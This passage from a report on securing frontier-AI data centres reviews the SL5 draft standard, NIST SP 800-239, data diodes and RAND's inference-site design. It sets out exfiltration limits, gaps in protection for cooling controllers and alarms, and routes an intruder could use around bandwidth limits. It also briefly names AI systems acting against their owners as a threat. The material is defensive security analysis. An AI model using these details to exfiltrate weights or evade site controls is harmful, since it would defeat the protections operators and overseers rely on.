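The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre firms. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wrote it mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. It wants these companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

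The SL5 draft standard concentrates on work that has to start years ahead, because six months is too short to shield a building or redesign a chip. Thiergart and colleagues call the draft a partial overlay, an incomplete set of additions to the controls in NIST's SP 800-53. The ordinary SP 800-53 controls still apply, including to links the draft doesn't mention, but those links have no SL5 requirements of their own yet. The complete version will build on US Defense Department rules for classified systems.

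RAND's original scale covered only the theft of weights. The SL5 draft standard also aims to protect the integrity and availability of models, research, inputs and outputs, but most of its specific rules for links deal with theft.

### Red Zones, Black Zones and weight enclaves

The draft divides a site by whether machines have a network path to protected information. Any machine with such a path belongs in a Red Zone, a hardened area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, built to an adapted version of the US rules for SCIFs. Machines without such a path may stay in a Black Zone, even in the same building.

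The machines in the Red Zones form the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several buildings or cities. The weights stay in weight enclaves, which are smaller networks inside it that run only approved and signed software. Researchers can't write code interactively in an enclave. They have to test and sign a program before running it there, or run their experiments elsewhere on the SL5 Network.

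Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no two may connect directly over a network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. To make copying a 1-terabyte model take a year, the limit would have to be about 250 kilobits a second. At five bytes per token, that allows about 6,300 tokens a second, enough for roughly 125 conversations at 50 tokens a second.

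A company might do internal research within such a limit, especially if it removes the model's working notes from each answer before sending it out, as the drafters suggest, but it could not run a popular public chatbot. The drafters acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than everything that legitimately leaves the enclave. Small secrets, such as training code, depend on the air gap around the whole network.

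Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. The SL5 draft requires a protected distribution system (PDS) for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is already encrypted. This is stricter than the rule for SCIFs, which applies only to unencrypted traffic.

That rule is clear for links between two buildings on one campus but less clear for links between cities. The draft's summary refers to conduit for "nearby connections", but the rule itself sets no distance. A model's answer to a researcher in another city starts inside an enclave, and the draft does not specify whether it still counts as enclave traffic once it reaches the wider SL5 Network. If it does, the company would need hundreds of kilometres of guarded conduit, which is very unlikely to be the intent.

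Other rules cover signals that leak by radio or through the power line. Red Zones need radio shielding, and their power supply needs conditioning so that nobody outside can tell from the power line what the chips are doing. Racks that process the protected models need their own 100-decibel shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. The drafters have not settled whether every such rack needs the full amount.

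Applied to four of the links in this report, the draft gives the following results.

| Link | Zone | What the draft requires | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC network in a weight enclave | Red | No outside connection, a limit on data leaving the enclave, conduit if the cable leaves the Red Zone | Separation of BMCs from one another, their firmware and their settings |
| Cooling controller with no path to secrets | Black | Nothing specific to its commands or readings | Almost everything |
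| Alarm line from a Red Zone to the guards | Starts in Red, may end in Black | SCIF alarm rules and a deadline for the guards | Alarms on plant rooms outside the Red Zone |
| Server log feed | Red | No outside connection, a limit on data leaving the enclave | Which records to send, and how to stop an intruder from editing them |

### Server management inside the Red Zone

The draft has no rule that names BMCs, but a BMC in an enclave belongs in the Red Zone because it has a path to the weights. NVIDIA's researchers showed that a BMC can take over its server. The management switches and the administrators' workstations belong in the Red Zone too. An engineer could not log in from home, but could from a remote office that the company had built as a Red Zone.

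Under the rules, each enclave also needs its own management network, and any connection from that network to the rest of the site has to count towards the enclave's speed limit. An operator might normally connect every BMC on a site to one network, but if that network joined two enclaves, it would break the ban on connecting them. A thief could also use the management network to get around the limit on the main connection if it continued into the rest of the SL5 Network without a speed limit.

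The draft's rules for AI chips provide the strongest protection against a hijacked BMC. They require chips to decrypt data only internally and to deny the server access to the memory that holds the decrypted data. An intruder who moved from the BMC to the server would then find only encrypted weights. Chips on sale don't yet meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and makers don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks.

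A secure chip still stops working when the BMC switches off its server. The SL5 draft's rules on device identity and signed firmware apply to AI chips, and the draft relies on existing US rules for start-up checks on other components. It also requires two people to approve certain commands. The operator chooses which ones, with an emphasis on weights and encryption keys, so mass power-offs are covered only if the operator adds them. The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal to treat server management as Tier 0 could fill much of this gap, since it also builds on SP 800-53.

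### A cooling controller with no path to secrets

A controller that runs a Red Zone's pumps and chillers may sit in a Black Zone if it has no connection to the Red Zone's computers. The draft requires no encryption, device certificates or conduit for it there. The draft bans outside connections only for the SL5 Network, so the controller's supplier can keep its remote access. The draft mentions pipes, ducts and power lines only to prevent them from weakening the Red Zone's walls or letting signals escape.

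A networked power meter that measures each rack and reports to a BMS in the Black Zone sends out, in digital form, the kind of information that the power conditioning is meant to hide. The operator has to decide whether such readings count as protected information.

Liquid cooling makes the boundary harder to draw, because the pipes and their sensors run into the racks. The draft bans wireless devices in Red Zones, so each sensor needs a cable. A cable that carries only a voltage representing the temperature probably isn't a network path, but a BACnet cable might be, because messages can travel over it in both directions.

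New cooling systems may also need more information from the computers. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on AI data centres lists a Hewlett Packard Enterprise talk about AI agents that manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together. If such a system connects the cooling controller to the protected servers, the controller belongs in the Red Zone.

The controller would be more secure inside the network that the draft protects, but harder to maintain. The supplier would lose its remote connection, and its engineers would need a constant escort on site. Leaving the controller outside is cheaper and may be safe enough for the weights. But an intruder could then overheat the hall, as in BRG's scenario, without entering the protected network.

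### Alarm lines and log feeds

Alarm lines get more protection because the draft adopts the SCIF chapter on intrusion detection. Sensors must cover every entrance to a Red Zone and detect movement inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers.

A hall full of running servers looks more like open storage, although an operator might argue that a locked rack is a container. The classification matters because the cage described earlier resists intruders for eight minutes, so guards who took 15 minutes would arrive seven minutes too late.

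The alarm rules cover only Red Zones, so a pump room in a Black Zone could meet them without an alarm, although the SL5 draft encourages fences and controlled areas around Red Zones. The conduit rule applies only to enclave traffic and doesn't cover the alarm line. Whether that line is encrypted depends on the SCIF rules, which let the accrediting official waive encryption. In the SL5 draft, that official is the company's own security chief or site security manager. The draft lists as an open question whether a company's approval of its own site gives meaningful assurance.

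One rule bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones as part of a control on video conferencing and similar equipment. If an operator took it literally, it could reduce security by excluding security cameras. The rule probably isn't meant to cover those, but a later version should make that clear.

Server logs can contain secrets, so they stay inside the Red Zone. They may travel from an enclave to a monitoring team elsewhere on the SL5 Network, but they share the limited outbound capacity with the model's answers. At 1 megabit a second, an enclave can send 10.8 gigabytes a day. If its servers produced a terabyte of measurements a day, they would have to discard or summarise about 99 per cent of it. The draft standard recommends processing data inside the enclave and sending out only what people need.

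An outside monitoring service could not receive a live feed, so a supplier who normally diagnoses faults from one would have to send an engineer. The draft calls for tamper-evident records of the checks on AI chips, but not for tamper-evident logs from BMCs, doors or chillers.

### Whether sabotage is in the threat model

Under the SL5 draft standard, the number of SCIF construction rules a company has to follow depends on which threats it puts first. It can concentrate on the theft of weights and keys, or also plan for sabotage, AI systems that act against their owner, and the theft of research methods. Thiergart and colleagues don't list which construction rules go with which choice, and two companies could both follow the draft but build quite different sites.

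Planning only against theft does not address sabotage, though there is a reasonable case for it because it costs less and a company can recover from an outage but not from the loss of its weights. The SL5 draft standard says that states have strong reasons to obtain advanced models or to stop rivals from having them. A state that wants to stop a rival has little need to break into an enclave if it can disable the cooling.

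*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) uses STPA, a safety-engineering method, to plan for an attack by a state. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then works back to the commands and readings that could cause each one. If the list includes a week without training, the analysis includes the cooling controller whether or not it has a path to secrets. The method depends on people who know the equipment, and Comer and Young concluded that only subject experts could make the details both general and accurate.

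### The drafters' open questions

The drafters ask how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that separate Red Zones share. If two halls have their own walls, networks and staff but share a chilled-water plant, an intruder who stops the plant stops both halls, so neither can back up the other. Replacing a shared plant of four chillers and a spare with two independent plants would take six chillers instead of five, because each plant would need its own spare. The operator would also have to duplicate pumps and controls. Guo and Tomlinson mention a related danger that on a site with several tenants, one might use power or heat to attack another.

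The drafters have also not decided how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail closed. A link that needs two devices in series is down more often than a link that needs one. If each device is out of action 0.1 per cent of the time, a link that needs both is down for about 17.5 hours a year. A second pair on another route would cut this to about two minutes if the pairs failed independently. They might not if they shared a supplier, so the company would need devices from four suppliers.

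Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a long-distance link can resist a top state, even with several encryption devices in a row. This open question has the largest consequences. For now, large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. A van that delivers 100 terabytes a day carries as much data as a 9-gigabit-per-second link, but the data can arrive a day late, by which time a training run that exchanges results every second would have taken 86,400 steps.

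The SL5 draft standard suggests that sites might carry out reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, separately and combine their results once a day, but it calls the idea speculative. It also accepts that the rule may make training across several sites impossible, although some companies have already built networks for this, and it asks for evidence that would justify changing the rule.

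### NIST's separate work on facilities

NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), uses a different boundary. It covers the computing environment, which it divides into zones for computing, storage, access and management. BMCs connect to the management zone, which also handles logging and intrusion detection. The cooling controller and the alarm line are outside the boundary. SP 800-239 acknowledges that an attack on power or cooling could interrupt service, but it leaves those systems, the buildings, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort.

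Their recommendations are also looser than the SL5 rules. They mention speed limits on data entering and leaving as an option for some high-security sites, and physical air gaps as sometimes necessary. That flexibility suits a document meant for many kinds of AI data centre, most of which must serve customers over the internet.

Splitting the work makes sense, because specialists in server firmware rarely know much about chillers. But some defences depend on both sides, such as checking the cooling plant's readings against those from the BMCs. Both parts of the eventual NIST guidance would need to cover such defences.

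NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced the July 2026 workshop as part of its effort to develop standards. The topics included OT, construction and power. The agenda included a discussion of facilities security and a talk by Tomlinson on a framework for the whole standard, which suggests the facilities work was still at an early stage. In August 2026, the July draft was the only published version of Guo and Tomlinson's SP 800-239.

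Luis Cosio, one of the SL5 drafters, presented another overlay, AI705, at the workshop. Judging by its title, it adapts the SCIF rules for work areas and stray signals, so it may not cover cooling controls in much detail. Meanwhile, operators can use NIST's general OT guide, SP 800-82, but they have to adapt it to liquid-cooled AI halls themselves.

### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre link usually has two strands, one for each direction. A data diode has a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side, with no equipment for sending anything back, so software on either side can't reverse the flow. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an intruder who takes control of it can change the rule. Buyers of a "one-way" product therefore need to check whether hardware or software enforces the direction.

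Many network programs can't use a diode directly, because the sender waits for the receiver to confirm each batch of data and the diode blocks the reply. So a small computer on the sending side accepts the data, confirms it and transmits it across the diode. Another computer on the far side reassembles the data and passes it on.

The receiver can't request a missing packet again. The sender can instead add an extra packet to every ten, calculated so that the receiver can rebuild any one of them. This takes 10 per cent more capacity, whereas sending everything twice takes 100 per cent more. If two packets in the same group go missing, the receiver can't rebuild them.

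The right direction for a data diode depends on what needs protection. A diode that only lets data out suits a cooling plant, where the danger is commands from outside. A diode that only lets data into a secret network keeps secrets from leaving, although a hostile file can still enter. This inward design follows the Bell–LaPadula model, a set of rules from 1970s military computing that lets information move to a more secret level but not a less secret one.

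Data diodes are a well-established technology. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) cites a 1988 paper on networks with "digital diodes" and an open-source design from 2022. An operator who wants a one-way link for chiller readings doesn't have to wait for a finished SL5 standard.

### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 site for running trained models. The site would use strict partitions, one-way data diodes and formally verified rules for communication between the partitions to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the data used in inference.

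Partitions limit what an intruder gains from one successful attack. If one machine receives prompts, another runs the model and a third releases the answers, taking over the first doesn't immediately give access to the weights. The operator can then put the most effort into securing the few connections between the machines.

An inference service must receive prompts and send answers, so a single diode is not enough. With one diode for each direction, a site still has two-way communication, and an intruder who controlled the machine running the model could try to send weights out disguised as answers. The diodes do separate the two paths, which makes each easier to check. For instance, a small program on the outgoing path could release only text of a limited length at a limited speed.

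Formal verification can show that such a program obeys its rules for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing checks only the inputs somebody thought to try. Proofs are much easier to write for small programs, which fits RAND's emphasis on components with as few features as possible. But a proof covers only the rules specified, so a proof about the length and speed of answers would not cover signals in the site's power use.

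A proof also applies to a particular version of the software, so an update may require a new proof. This is one good reason to keep the software fixed. RAND lists fixed software among the constraints of its design, along with limited connectivity and restricted physical access.

One-way links also change daily administration. An outward diode can carry logs and temperatures to engineers outside, who can see that a server has failed but can't log in to its BMC to restart it, because a login needs traffic in both directions. Someone on site has to restart it, or the operator has to install a program that restarts failed servers automatically. If the cooling system also sends its data out through a diode, the supplier can receive readings but can't send commands.

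Removing these links is less convenient for the operator, but it also stops outside intruders from using them. Someone who broke into a refrigeration supplier, as happened in the attack on France's blood service, would have no connection into the data centre. An insider, or malicious software in an approved update, could still reach the controls.

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the design's constraints limit wider use. A general-purpose site would struggle with all of these constraints. Engineers who train models change their code constantly. Services that look up outside documents or live data must send a request and receive a reply each time. Providers also often replace their models and software, sometimes to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

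Emergency response is a less obvious match than national security. Emergency workers need a system that is available during a disaster, and repairs may be slow at a site that few people can enter. Emergency workers would probably want a second site in another region.

RAND considers the technologies proven and thinks construction could begin today, but it also calls for detailed design and prototypes. This is sensible because components that work separately may not work together under the load of a large AI service.

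### Staff, repairs and cost

Repairs could be one of the largest running costs of an SL5 training site. Two people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Researchers estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips has one failure every half hour, or 48 a day. If each took two people an hour to repair by hand, repairs would fill twelve eight-hour shifts a day. Many faults need only a restart, so the real number should be lower, but the site would also need cover for nights, holidays and illness.

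Those people are hard to find and replace. Thiergart and colleagues want the company to screen them again at least every 13 months, but doubt that private background checks are enough against a state and suggest that governments may have to help. RAND similarly thought that some measures to protect research methods from highly capable states might need government support and years of preparation.

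An inference site can tolerate more broken machines than a training site can. Suppose it has 1,000 servers, needs 900 and loses 1 per cent of the working ones each month. It could run for about ten months before anyone had to go in to replace the broken ones. A training site can keep spare servers too, but each failure may still interrupt the run. Restricted access is therefore a much smaller burden for RAND's design than it would be for a large training cluster.

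For companies that can't accept either burden yet, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out a less demanding standard. Its 262 controls, also adapted from SP 800-53, protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND estimates that a company could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. Because the standard is about weights, an operator would still need a separate plan to protect the cooling and power from sabotage.

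The SL5 draft is the better choice for a company that must train new models and let researchers work with them. It is also the more urgent of the two to consider before construction, because adding shielding and a continuous enclosure to a finished hall could close it for months. RAND's design suits a finished model with a small group of users who can accept fixed software. A company could use both by training the model at an SL5 site and delivering it on encrypted disks to an inference site built to RAND's design. It would then have to guard the disks in transit and send the keys separately.
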